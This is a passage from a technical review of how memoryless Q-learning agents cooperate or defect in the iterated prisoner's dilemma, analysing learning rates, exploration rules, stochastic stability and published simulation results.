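To predict the length of a spell, Moriyama and colleagues followed one agent that starts with Q(D) = 1 and whose Q(C) has risen to 4.1. Every time it defects by chance against a cooperator, it receives 5, and its Q(D) moves a quarter of the way there. After k such defections,

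Q(D) = 5 − 4 × 0.75ᵏ.

| Lone defections so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(D) | 2 | 2.75 | 3.31 | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.29 |

The sixth defection takes Q(D) past 4.1, and the agent switches to favouring defection. This happened in one of the published runs, where the agent began to favour cooperation at game 665, defected by chance five times without changing its preference, and switched at its sixth defection, in game 790.

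The opponent can also end the spell, and this depends less on chance. If the opponent defects while the agent cooperates, the agent receives 0 and its Q(C) falls by a quarter, from 4.1 to 3.08. Early in a spell, Q(D) is still lower than this, so the agent keeps cooperating and the next few rounds of cooperation raise Q(C) again. But once the agent has defected three times, its Q(D) is 3.31, and a single defection by the opponent makes it switch to defection.

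While both agents favour cooperation, a given agent defects alone with probability 0.05 × 0.95, or once in about 21 games. One route, six such defections, takes 126.3 games on average. The other, three defections by the agent followed by one from the opponent, takes 84.2. The first route requires the opponent not to defect during the roughly 63 games between the agent's third and sixth defections, which happens only about 4% of the time. Weighting the two durations by 4% and 96% gives a predicted mean of 85.9 games.

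The observed mean was 73.1 games. An earlier calculation by Moriyama and colleagues predicted only 9.3 because it assumed that the first chance defection would end cooperation. Allowing for recovery therefore accounts for most of the duration, but overestimates it by about 17%.

The main reason is that many spells don't begin with the estimates that the calculation assumes. Suppose A has already defected by chance five times and B three times, so that their Q(D) values are 4.05 and 3.31, while both have a Q(C) of about 4.1. A now defects once more. A's Q(D) rises to 4.29 and B's Q(C) falls to 3.08, so both agents favour defection and the spell ends. One round of mutual defection then lowers A's Q(D) to 3.47 and B's to 2.73. Both are below the frozen Q(C) values of 4.1 and 3.08, so the agents immediately cooperate again, which didn't happen in the first trace. The new spell is more fragile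 because A's Q(D) starts at 3.47 instead of 1, so two more chance defections will end it, rather than the six in the calculation.

The counts from the experiment fit this account. When an agent's own defections ended a spell, it had made four of them on average instead of the predicted six. When the opponent's defection ended the spell, the agent had made about two instead of three. The calculation also leaves out any defection by the opponent before the final one, although the opponent explores just as often. In about 7% of spells, both agents switched to favouring defection at the same moment, which the calculation ignores too.

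In the published counts, exactly one agent defected in 5.5% of games, which is hard to explain because with ε = 0.1 the share should be at least 9.5%, whichever actions the two agents favour. If the agents explored at less than the stated rate, the predicted spells should be longer than 85.9 games, and the close match with the observed duration would be partly luck. The number of defections needed to end a spell would not change, because it doesn't depend on ε.

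### Payoffs that favour cooperation

Setting Q(D) against Q(C) in the same way for other payoffs shows that an agent needs k lone defections to end a spell, where k is the smallest whole number for which

(1 − α)ᵏ < (T − R)/(T − P).

As R approaches T, the right-hand side approaches zero and k grows without limit. An agent that earns nearly the temptation payoff by cooperating has to defect many times before its estimates reflect the difference.

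In their 2014 experiments, Moriyama and colleagues varied R over a much wider range, with T = 100, P = 1 and S = 0. They again used α = 0.25, γ = 0 and ε = 0.1. They did 1,000 runs of 1,000 games for each value of R and left out the first 100 games of each run. The values in the two middle columns of the table come from applying the formulas above to these payoffs. The "wait" is the number of rounds of mutual defection that must follow a lone defection, in the worst case, before one joint cooperation can restart a spell of cooperation.

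| R | Lone defections that end a spell | Wait before a restart | Mutual cooperation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 rounds | 1.1% |
| 50 | 3 | 3 rounds | 10.5% |
| 90 | 8 | 1 round | 67.6% |
| 99 | 16 | 1 round | 73.4% |

All four games easily pass the worst-case test for escape, since even at R = 10 the learning rate only has to exceed 0.1. They differ in how the temptation payoff compares with the reward for joint cooperation. At R = 10, one lone defection lifts Q(D) from 1 to 25.75, far above the most that cooperation can yield, so joint cooperation in the next few rounds cannot raise Q(C) above it. At R = 99, the same defection raises Q(D) by the same amount, but Q(C) is close to 99 in an established spell of cooperation, and one joint cooperation adds almost 25 to a Q(C) of zero.

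The low figure at R = 10 is weaker evidence of a failure to cooperate than it seems, because two agents who took turns exploiting each other would average 50 a game, five times the payoff from mutual cooperation. At R = 90 and R = 99, mutual cooperation is the best the pair can do. At this exploration rate, two agents that always favoured cooperation would both cooperate in only about 90% of games, so the 73.4% at R = 99 is not far below the maximum.

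## Does a faster learning rate help or hurt cooperation?

A high learning rate makes it easier for two memoryless learners to start cooperating and also to stop, because one lucky joint cooperation or one accidental defection can change whether Q(C) or Q(D) is higher. Which effect matters more depends largely on how the agents explore. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, slow learning made cooperation rarer under Boltzmann exploration and more common under ε-greedy exploration.

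### Two theorems for the fastest learners

Waltman and Kaymak's theorems cover memoryless learners with α = 1, γ = 0 and almost no exploration. At α = 1 an estimate is the action's latest payoff, so Q(C) is always R or S and Q(D) is always T or P. The two agents' estimates and last moves can combine in 16 ways. Without exploration, the agents soon settle into mutual cooperation, with Q(C) = R and Q(D) = P, or mutual defection, with Q(C) = S and Q(D) = P.

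After that, the pair's behavior can change only if an agent makes an error, meaning it chooses the action with the lower estimate. In the standard game, a single error (marked with an asterisk) ends cooperation within four rounds.

| Round | A | B | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | D* | C | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | D | D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
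| 3 | C | D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier trace at α = 0.5, A returns to cooperation while B is still defecting, earns 0 and stops cooperating. If both agents had defected by error in round 1, each would have received 1, leaving its Q(D) unchanged at 1, and both would have cooperated again in round 2.

Mutual defection persists after one agent cooperates by error, as it does at lower learning rates. The agents stop defecting only if both cooperate by error in the same round.

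Under ε-greedy exploration, every error has probability ε/2. Two cooperating agents therefore produce a lone defection about once in 1/ε rounds, while two defecting agents cooperate at the same time only once in 4/ε² rounds. At ε = 0.01, these are once in 100 rounds and once in 40,000. The pair cooperates about ε/4 of the time, or 0.25% in this example, and this share goes to zero as ε does. Waltman and Kaymak proved that play under this rule converges to mutual defection whatever the payoffs.

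Under Boltzmann exploration, an error is rarer the further the action's estimate lies behind. If the gap is G and the temperature τ is low, the probability is about exp(−G/τ). In mutual defection the gap is P − S, so both agents err together with probability exp(−2(P − S)/τ). In mutual cooperation the gap is R − P, and either agent can make the fatal error, so the probability is about 2 exp(−(R − P)/τ). In the long run, the pair must leave each situation as often as it enters it. The time it spends cooperating, divided by the time it spends defecting, is therefore

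½ exp([(R − P) − 2(P − S)]/τ).

As τ goes to zero, this ratio grows without limit if R − P is greater than 2(P − S), and shrinks to zero if it is smaller. So play converges to mutual cooperation exactly when

R − P > 2(P − S),

and to mutual defection when the inequality is reversed. If the two sides are equal, the ratio stays at one half and the pair cooperates a third of the time. The standard game lies exactly on this boundary, because both sides are 2.

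The condition does not include the temptation payoff T. A settled cooperator has Q(D) = P because its opponent also defected the last time it did. It therefore estimates that defecting would lower its payoff by R − P, although defecting alone would actually raise it by T − R. If an agent does receive T, one round of mutual defection resets Q(D) to P, so T never affects the gap that an error has to overcome. Boltzmann learners thus cooperate because they rarely make an error that would have raised their payoff.

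### Simulations with slower learners

Waltman and Kaymak then tested learning rates below 1. They used four sets of payoffs, and for each combination of payoffs, learning rate and exploration rule they ran 50 games of 500,000 rounds. The agents explored often at first and less over time. The table shows how many of the 50 games ended with both agents cooperating. Nearly all the others ended with both defecting.

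| S, P, R, T | Exploration | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | Boltzmann | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | ε-greedy | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | Boltzmann | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | ε-greedy | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | Boltzmann | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | ε-greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | Boltzmann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
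| 0, 3, 6, 10 | ε-greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorems predict the results well at α = 1. The first two payoff sets satisfy the Boltzmann condition (8 > 2 and 7 > 4), and almost every pair using Boltzmann exploration cooperated. The last set fails the condition (3 < 6), and no Boltzmann pair cooperated. The third set is on the boundary (4 = 4), where the formula predicts cooperation in about 17 of 50 games, compared with 10 in the simulations. Under ε-greedy exploration, no pair with α = 1 was cooperating at the end.

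The reversal is clearest in the second payoff set. When α fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the number of cooperating Boltzmann pairs dropped from 50 to 1, while the number of cooperating ε-greedy pairs rose from 2 to 13. Slow learning did not help either kind of pair in the last two sets, where the reward for mutual cooperation is only 6.

The agents were still exploring when these games ended, with ε at about 0.0067 in round 500,000 on Waltman and Kaymak's schedule. If the games had continued on that schedule, each agent would have made over 300 more errors, so some of the ε-greedy pairs that were cooperating in the last round may well have stopped later. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) measures the share of time spent cooperating instead of relying on a single round, though its learners remember the previous round.

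### Why the two rules respond differently

Waltman and Kaymak report the reversal without explaining it, but the reason may be that cooperation survives more errors when agents learn slowly. Under ε-greedy exploration, errors remain common even when they appear to lose a lot of reward, so cooperation lasts only if it can survive them. With the payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10, a cooperating agent with α = 1 switches to defection after one lone defection. By the formula for the length of a spell, the switch takes 4 lone defections at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.2 and 43 at α = 0.05.

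Long spells are only part of the explanation. Between the round in which ε reached 0.1 and the end of the game, each agent made about 4,700 errors, enough to end a hundred spells of 43 errors each. The 48 pairs that were cooperating at the end must therefore have resumed cooperation many times. Slow learning also makes it easier to resume cooperation. Suppose that at α = 0.05, A has already defected alone 42 times and B 20 times, and A now defects alone again.

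| Round | A | B | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 9 | 8.96 | 9 | 6.77 |
| 1 | D* | C | 9 | 9.01 | 8.55 | 6.77 |
| 2 | D | C | 9 | 9.06 | 8.12 | 6.77 |
| 6 | D | C | 9 | 9.23 | 6.62 | 6.77 |
| 7 | D | D | 9 | 8.82 | 6.62 | 6.48 |
| 8 | C | C | 9 | 8.82 | 6.74 | 6.48 |

A exploits B for six rounds, until B's Q(C) drops just below its Q(D). Both then defect once. That single payoff of 1 lowers each agent's Q(D) by only a few per cent, but this is enough to bring it below Q(C), so both return to cooperation together. In the α = 1 trace, the estimates jumped between extremes, and B's Q(C) was already 0 when A was ready to cooperate again.

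Boltzmann pairs need this protection less. With the payoffs 0, 2, 9 and 10, the temperature at the end of the game is about 0.5, and an agent with Q(C) = 9 and Q(D) = 2 defects by mistake less than once in a million rounds. A pair that has settled into cooperation is therefore fairly safe at any learning rate. Reaching cooperation is harder, because the temperature starts at 10 and the agents at first choose almost at random. A slow learner's estimates then average many payoffs for each action and are correctly higher for defection. By the time the temperature is low enough to protect cooperation, the pair is probably defecting.

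Cooperation then depends on luck, especially when agents learn slowly. At τ = 0.5, two agents with Q(C) = 0 and Q(D) = 2 both cooperate in about 0.03% of rounds. At α = 0.2, one round of mutual cooperation raises each agent's Q(C) to 1.8, nearly level with Q(D), and the chance that both cooperate again in the next round is 16%. At α = 0.05, it raises Q(C) to only 0.45, and the chance is 0.2%. At this slower rate, the agents will usually each cooperate several times while the other defects before both cooperate again, which gradually reverses the gain in Q(C).

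Lowering P from 2 to 1 substantially changes the chance of a second joint cooperation at α = 0.05, to about 6%. This may be why 48 slow Boltzmann pairs cooperated with the first payoff set and only one with the second. Waltman and Kaymak note that some of those 48 pairs took a long time to reach cooperation.

### Stochastic stability

Waltman and Kaymak proved their theorems by solving for the long-run probabilities of all 16 situations. They point out that they could have got the same results by using a method from evolutionary game theory to find the stochastically stable states, those in which a system's share of time does not shrink to zero as errors become ever rarer. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, used this method to study people who usually choose the best reply to what they know of others' past behaviour but occasionally make mistakes. Several conventions can last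 indefinitely if nobody makes mistakes, but when mistakes are very rare, the population typically follows one particular convention almost all the time.

To apply the method, we first find the states that learners never leave without errors. Next we find the most likely sequence of errors leading from each of these states to each of the others. Finally we let the error rate go to zero and see which states the learners still spend time in. If all errors are about equally likely, only the number of errors matters, and learners will spend more time in a state that takes two simultaneous errors to leave than in one that takes a single error.

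Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the convention a population settles on can depend on whether errors are equally likely in every state. In their example, each member of a population plays one of two actions against everybody else. If everyone plays the first action, each earns 8 per opponent, and if everyone plays the second, each earns 6. Both conventions sustain themselves, but mistakes by about 40% of a large population can overturn the first, while overturning the second takes about 60%. With equal error rates, the population therefore ends up at the second convention, which pays less. But if people make fewer mistakes when they are doing well, so that the error rate is ε near the second convention and εᵃ near the first, the population ends up at the first convention when a is greater than about 3/2.

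The Boltzmann condition has the same form. A cooperating learner's error rate is its defecting error rate raised to the power (R − P)/(P − S). It takes two errors to leave mutual defection but only one to leave mutual cooperation, so this power must be greater than 2 for cooperation to prevail in the long run, which is Waltman and Kaymak's inequality. Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that almost any long-run outcome of the error-free process can survive under some choice of how the error rates vary, so long-run predictions about Q-learners depend on how they are assumed to explore.

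Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, replied that a sensible account of mistakes may restore the original predictions. In their model, players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, but care takes effort, so they take more of it where a mistake would lose them more. More harmful mistakes are then rarer, yet under mild conditions all error rates still shrink to zero at the same speed, so counting errors gives the original predictions again. Under Boltzmann exploration, error rates shrink at different speeds. An error with a gap of 2 has roughly the square of the probability of an error with a gap of 1, so the ratio of the first probability to the second goes to zero as the temperature falls. The Q-learner's gap also comes from old payoffs, whereas the players in van Damme and Weibull's model respond to what they would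 actually lose by making a mistake.

### Learning rates between 0 and 1

Xu and Zhao proved that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable state for ε-greedy learners, whatever their learning rate. The learning rate affects only how long cooperation takes to disappear. Slow learners may need many separate errors to get from cooperation to lasting defection, but this number, N, is finite, and the wait is on the order of N/ε rounds. Leaving lasting defection requires two errors at once, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. However large N is, the second wait is longer once ε is small enough.

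Under Boltzmann exploration, the learning rate can change the final outcome too. Dolgopolov used stochastic stability to derive the closed-form relation between learning rate and payoffs that determines which outcome the learners reach. The findings also apply to pairs of learners that use different exploration rules. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov's analysis assumes γ = 0 and extends Waltman and Kaymak's from α = 1 to arbitrary learning rates. They also report that it finds mutual cooperation stochastically stable under certain conditions when learners use Boltzmann exploration.

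The effect of the first error shows why such a relation has to involve α. At α = 1, a lone defection raises the agent's Q(D) to T and cooperation collapses. At a lower learning rate, it raises Q(D) only to P + α(T − P), which may still be below R. The pair then keeps cooperating, but the gap between the Q-values is smaller, so the next error is more likely than the first. If two defecting agents cooperate jointly by error, their Q(C) may rise but stay below Q(D). They then keep defecting, but their next joint error is more likely. Below α = 1, learners can therefore remain in many different states, with gaps of different sizes, and T influences how quickly the gap closes.

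Xu and Zhao also studied how long ε-greedy learners cooperate before they settle into defection. They used the investment version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a higher growth factor g makes defecting less tempting. Their agents were memoryless but had γ = 0.99, and ε was fixed at 0.00001. Cooperation appeared once g reached about 1.6 with α = 0.05, but only from about 1.8 with α = 0.005.

This seems to contradict Waltman and Kaymak's finding that slow ε-greedy learners cooperate more, but the experiments differ in run length and discount factor. Waltman and Kaymak gave every pair 500,000 rounds, so the slow learners had less time, relative to their learning speed, to stop cooperating. Xu and Zhao lengthened their simulations in proportion to 1/α, which gave the slower learners ten times as many rounds. Xu and Zhao's agents also had a high discount factor, which changes the effect of the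 learning rate.

Xu and Zhao describe the path to lasting defection as a random walk in which each error moves the pair a step closer or further away. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, so the pair needs more steps to get there. But when γ is high, a lower learning rate also makes steps away from defection less likely. An agent that tries an action adds γ times its best current estimate to the payoff it receives, so even a trial with a disappointing payoff can raise an estimate that earlier losses had lowered. The larger αγ is, the more often errors move the pair back away from lasting defection.

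The direction the walk drifts matters far more than its length. By Xu and Zhao's formula, a 20-step walk in which each error moves the pair forward with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.2 takes 180 errors on average to finish. Swapping the two probabilities raises the average to about 99,500.

These opposing effects make the relation between learning speed and cooperation irregular. At g = 1.4, faster learning always brought lasting defection sooner. At g = 1.6, raising α first shortened the wait for lasting defection, then lengthened it, and then shortened it again. At γ = 0.99, the walk drifted towards defection with α = 0.05 but away from it with α = 0.15, where the pair took far longer to settle. For strictly myopic learners αγ is zero, so in this model slower learning should only prolong the wait. That agrees with Waltman and Kaymak's ε-greedy results.

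### Why the escape condition doesn't predict the outcome

The one-step escape condition, α > (P − S)/(R − S), wrongly predicts which learners cooperate in several of these simulations. For the payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10, the threshold is 1/9. With ε-greedy exploration, 48 of the 50 pairs with α = 0.05 were cooperating at the end, even though their learning rate was below the threshold. None of the pairs with α = 1 were, though their rate was well above it. With Boltzmann exploration and the payoffs 0, 2, 9 and 10, the threshold is 2/9, and all 50 pairs with α = 0.2, just below it, cooperated.

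The condition shows only whether one joint cooperation is enough to make two long-term defectors favour cooperation. It contains neither T nor the exploration rule, so it cannot be used to predict how often that joint cooperation happens or how soon a lone defection will undo it. A pair that meets the condition does have an easier way out of defection. At α = 1, however, every prisoner's dilemma meets it, because R is greater than P, and ε-greedy learners still end up defecting in all of them.

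## How much exploration can cooperation survive when learning steps are small?

At α = 1, a single chance move can end cooperation. When learning steps are very small, no single move matters much, because it takes many payoffs to change an estimate noticeably. The estimates then change predictably, so we can calculate how much exploration cooperation can survive. In the standard game, it survives an exploration rate of up to about 0.35 if both learners start with the same, fairly high estimates.

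### Equations for very small steps

Suppose two memoryless learners play n rounds in the time they used to take for one, and each update is n times smaller. As n grows, the random payoffs within any short period average out. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the estimates then follow a deterministic path for as long as neither agent's greedy action changes. Along this path, the estimate for action a changes at the rate

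dQ(a)/dt = α π(a) [r̄(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

where π(a) is the probability that the agent plays a, and r̄(a) is the average payoff of a against the opponent's current mix of actions. The bracket is the ordinary update with the payoff averaged. The factor π(a) appears because the agent updates an estimate only when it plays that action. Under ε-greedy exploration, π(a) is 1 − ε/2 for the greedy action and ε/2 for the other.

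With γ = 0, each estimate moves towards the average payoff of its action. The table gives these targets for the standard game with ε = 0.1. The speed is the fraction of the remaining distance that the estimate covers per round.

| Agent favours | Opponent favours | Target of Q(C) | Speed of Q(C) | Target of Q(D) | Speed of Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2.85 | 0.95α | 4.8 | 0.05α |
| C | D | 0.15 | 0.95α | 1.2 | 0.05α |
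| D | C | 2.85 | 0.05α | 4.8 | 0.95α |
| D | D | 0.15 | 0.05α | 1.2 | 0.95α |

Q(D) has the higher target in every row, so two agents that both favour defection can keep doing so indefinitely, with Q(C) at 0.15 and Q(D) at 1.2. If both favour cooperation, Q(D) rises towards 4.8 and eventually overtakes Q(C). Cooperation can therefore last only on the boundary where the two estimates are equal.

The idea of giving each estimate its own speed goes back to *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gomes and Kowalczyk, 2009), which tested it on the standard game with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4. One agent started out favouring cooperation and the other defection. At first the defector's Q(D) moved toward 4.2 and its Q(C) toward 2.4. After about 20 rounds the cooperator switched to defection, and the defector's targets dropped to 1.8 and 0.6 respectively. The medians of 5,000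 simulated runs followed the calculated curves well, but bent more smoothly because the switch came at a different time in each run. Both agents ended up defecting, but their estimates had started at only 0 and 1, so the test did not cover learners that start with high estimates.

### Sliding along the boundary

If two learners start with identical estimates, the deterministic equations keep them identical, so we need to follow only one Q(C) and one Q(D). Suppose these are both approximately q, again with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. If Q(C) is slightly higher, the first row of the table applies to both agents, and the difference Q(C) − Q(D) changes at the rate α(2.47 − 0.9q). If Q(D) is slightly higher, the last row applies, and the difference changes at the rate α(0.9q − 1.13).

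| Value of both estimates | If C is slightly ahead | If D is slightly ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.26 | C pulls further ahead | D pulls further ahead | The path leaves the boundary |
| 1.26 to 2.74 | C pulls further ahead | C catches up | The path crosses into cooperation |
| Above 2.74 | D catches up | C catches up | The path stays on the boundary |

In the last case, the agents switch between favouring C and favouring D so rapidly that Q(C) and Q(D) stay equal. Their common value can still change, so the path slides along the boundary. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse this motion with Filippov's method for equations that switch abruptly. This gives the share of time the agents must spend favouring each action for the two estimates to stay equal.

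In this example, the sliding stops at q = 2.84. While the agents favour cooperation, their occasional chance defections raise Q(D) by about 0.1α per round. While they favour defection, Q(D) falls by about 1.56α per round, sixteen times as fast, so the two changes cancel if the agents favour cooperation 94% of the time. The rise and fall of Q(C) cancel at the same ratio. If q starts a little above or below 2.84, it slides to that value.

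This resting point is what the learners' cycles shrink to as the learning steps get smaller. In those cycles, the learners cooperate for a while, defect briefly and return to cooperation with a nearly frozen Q(C).

### The exploration threshold

More exploration brings the speeds of the two estimates closer together, and at some exploration rate the resting point disappears. The algebra is simplest in the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, showed that when γ = 0 the resting value of both estimates must solve

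q² − (b − c)q + b(b − c)(ε/2)(1 − ε/2) = 0.

This equation has two distinct solutions only if b(1 − ε)² > c, or

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

The larger solution attracts the learners. If γ is above 0, (1 − γ)q replaces q, which rescales the estimates without moving the threshold.

Banchio and Mantegazza had already found this threshold in their investment game with growth factor g. Investing costs the investor 2 − g dollars and gives the other player g dollars. It is therefore a donation game with c = 2 − g and b = g, plus the $2 that each player starts with. Their proposition accordingly requires

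ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Two sentences in the paper's discussion reverse the condition, as if cooperation needed exploration above this level, but the proof supports the condition as stated here.

The two papers also agree on how much of the time the learners favour cooperation at the resting point. In the notation of the donation game, the share is

½ + [1/(2(1 − ε))] √[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)].

The next table applies these formulas to the investment game.

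| g | Threshold for ε | Share of time favouring C at ε = 0.1 | Share at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% | No resting point |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 98% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% | 97% |

As g rises, a player gains less by defecting, and the agents need more exploration to discover that defection earns more. At g = 1.8, cooperation survives even if the agents choose at random in almost two rounds out of three. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that experimenters usually set ε to 0.1 or less. Cooperation ends abruptly as ε rises. At the threshold the agents still favour cooperation half the time, but just above the threshold they end up favouring defection all the time.

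In the standard game, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so it is not a donation game. Banchio and Mantegazza give a longer condition for any symmetric prisoner's dilemma, which puts the standard game's threshold at about 0.35. Gomes and Kowalczyk's ε of 0.4 was above that threshold, so their agents would have had no cooperative resting point even with higher starting estimates.

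Banchio and Mantegazza compared the theory with learners that take steps of ordinary size by simulating pairs with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. According to the formula, cooperation can survive at this ε for any g above about 1.1. The simulated pairs mostly defected at low g and mostly cooperated at high g. Over the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, the share of time they favoured cooperation was close to the calculated share.

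### Starting estimates

These simulated agents all started with estimates above anything they could earn, which helped them cooperate. Mutual defection remains a resting point at every exploration rate, so below the threshold the starting estimates determine where a pair ends up. Geng and colleagues worked out how the outcome depends on these estimates when exploration is very rare and both agents start with the same ones. The pair ends up defecting only if it starts out favouring defection and its Q(C) is below P/(1 − γ), the long-run value of mutual defection. If the pair favours defection but Q(C) is higher than this, the agents defect until Q(D) drops below Q(C), and then they start cooperating.

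Starting estimates matter less if exploration begins above the threshold and then declines. Under the small-step equations, every pair first moves to mutual defection. When ε later falls below the threshold, a cooperative resting point appears, but the pair stays at the defecting one. This may be why none of Waltman and Kaymak's ε-greedy pairs, whose exploration rate started close to 1, cooperated with payoffs of 0, 2, 6 and 10 (twice those of the standard game).

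By the same reasoning, their pairs with payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10 should have defected too, yet 48 of the 50 pairs with α = 0.05 were cooperating at the end. This was probably due to chance, since steps of this size leave the estimates noisy. When two agents are defecting in this game at ε = 0.3, Q(D) exceeds Q(C) by an average of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so Q(C) will often exceed Q(D) by chance. In the doubled standard game, the average gap is 2.3 and its standard deviation is about 0.6, so this should happen very rarely.

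### Learners that start with different estimates

In practice, two agents that start out identical don't stay that way, because they explore at different moments. Without the symmetry, there are four estimates to follow and two boundaries, one for each agent. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the path of the estimates then becomes chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting estimates eventually leads to a completely different path. In their example, the distance between two paths grew by twenty orders of magnitude.

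The single resting point disappears as well. At g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, both agents can slide along their boundaries together only while their estimates are above 3.72, whatever mix of actions they play. No action has an average reward that high, so the estimates fall until the path leaves the boundaries, though it stays close to them. In one simulated path, both agents' estimates were almost tied more than 90% of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza take this as support for using the symmetric formula as an approximation, but they have no proof for the general case.

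Wunder and colleagues describe what such a path looks like. Their prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4 and the other standard payoffs, is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player, so its symmetric threshold is 0.42. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the agents, A and B, go through four phases:

1. Both favour cooperation, while chance defections slowly raise each agent's Q(D).
2. A's Q(D) overtakes its Q(C) first. A defects against B, and both of B's estimates fall until neither agent clearly favours either action.
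3. Play alternates between mutual cooperation and A defecting alone, and B's estimates keep falling.
4. B's estimates become so low that defection stays ahead for B whichever action A plays. B defects, A's estimates fall too, and both agents return to cooperation.

The cycle then restarts, but it never repeats exactly, and A and B may swap roles. If the fourth phase starts late, B defects for longer and the pair may end up in permanent mutual defection. In this game, two agents that both favour defection cannot return to cooperation once their estimates fall below about 1.21. Pairs that start with such low estimates never begin the cycle.

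At the symmetric resting point of this game, each learner would earn about 2.85 per round. In Wunder and colleagues' simulation, equivalent to about a million rounds with α = 0.0001, the two learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45. Falling out of step therefore lowered both learners' rewards, one considerably more than the other.

### Which games lead learners away from equilibrium

Wunder and colleagues divide games with two players and two actions into six classes, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. They first sort the games by their Nash equilibria. An equilibrium is pure if each player always takes one action, and mixed if the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They then ask whether another outcome would give both players more than the equilibrium, using the pure equilibrium with the lower payoffs if there are two.

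| Equilibria | No outcome is better for both | Some outcome is better for both |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed | Learners settle at the equilibrium (Matching Pennies) | Learners never settle (Spoiled Child) |
| Two pure, one mixed | Learners settle at a pure equilibrium (Bach or Stravinsky) | It depends on the starting estimates (Chicken) |
| One pure, with a dominant action | Learners settle at the equilibrium (Deadlock) | It depends on the starting estimates (Prisoner's Dilemma) |

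The two games in the last row show why a dominant action is not enough to make the learners predictable. In Deadlock, both players have a dominant action, and each gets 2 if both take it and 1 if neither does. Once the estimates have fallen from their high starting values, nothing draws the learners away from the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both players more than the equilibrium does, so Q(C) rises whenever the learners happen to favour cooperation together.

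Learners can gain from this in other games too. In Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive against a cautious opponent, but both do badly if both are aggressive. When the learners kept cycling in Wunder and colleagues' version, they got at least 5.7 on average, compared with 3.3 for each player in the mixed equilibrium and 1 for the worse-off player in a pure equilibrium.

### Cooperation from mistaken estimates

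Geng and colleagues consider this an unsatisfactory way to reach cooperation because it depends on too little exploration and on biased estimates, while defection remains the better action throughout. They therefore look for conditions under which cooperating is in each agent's interest.

The bias is large. At the resting point of the standard game with ε = 0.1, the opponent cooperates in about 90% of rounds. Against an opponent that kept cooperating at that rate, defecting would earn an average reward of about 4.6 per round and cooperating about 2.7, yet the agent values both at 2.84. It underestimates defection because much of its experience of defecting comes from the brief periods when both agents were defecting.

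An agent that acted on the correct figure would not earn 4.6 for long, however, because its opponent's Q(C) would fall quickly and the opponent would switch to defection. The agent would then earn about 1.2 a round. The estimate of 2.84 is too low for a single defection but too high for always defecting. Geng and colleagues are right that this is not why the agents cooperate, since a memoryless learner cannot represent its opponent's reaction. A better-informed player who replaced one of the learners could exploit the other, at least for a while.

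### Which rate goes to zero first

In the small-step equations, the share of time that a cooperating pair favours cooperation rises to 100% as ε goes to zero. This is compatible with the theorem that ε-greedy learners with α = 1 converge to defection as ε goes to zero, because the two results take the limits in different orders.

The α = 1 theorem and Xu and Zhao's extension to any other learning rate both hold the rate fixed while exploration, ε, goes to zero. As ε shrinks, the joint errors that move a pair out of defection become far rarer than the lone errors that end cooperation. Dolgopolov also takes the limit in ε before the limit in the learning rate.

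Wunder and colleagues let α go to zero first. At α = 0.001, a settled cooperator in the standard game changes its preference after 693 lone defections, compared with 7 at α = 0.1. When each switch depends on hundreds of small errors, random variation averages out. As α shrinks, a run of errors that would move the pair into lasting defection becomes less likely, and so does one that would move it out. In the limit neither happens, and the pair keeps to the pattern that its starting estimates led to. Letting ε go to zero afterwards only lengthens the periods of cooperation, in proportion to 1/ε.

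Real learners have fixed values of both rates, and which limit they are closer to depends on how many exploratory moves they make while an estimate changes. An estimate that the agent updates in nearly every round takes roughly 1/α rounds to change substantially, and in that time the agent makes about ε/(2α) exploratory moves. The averages in the small-step equations are accurate when this number is large, but single errors determine the outcome when it is close to zero.

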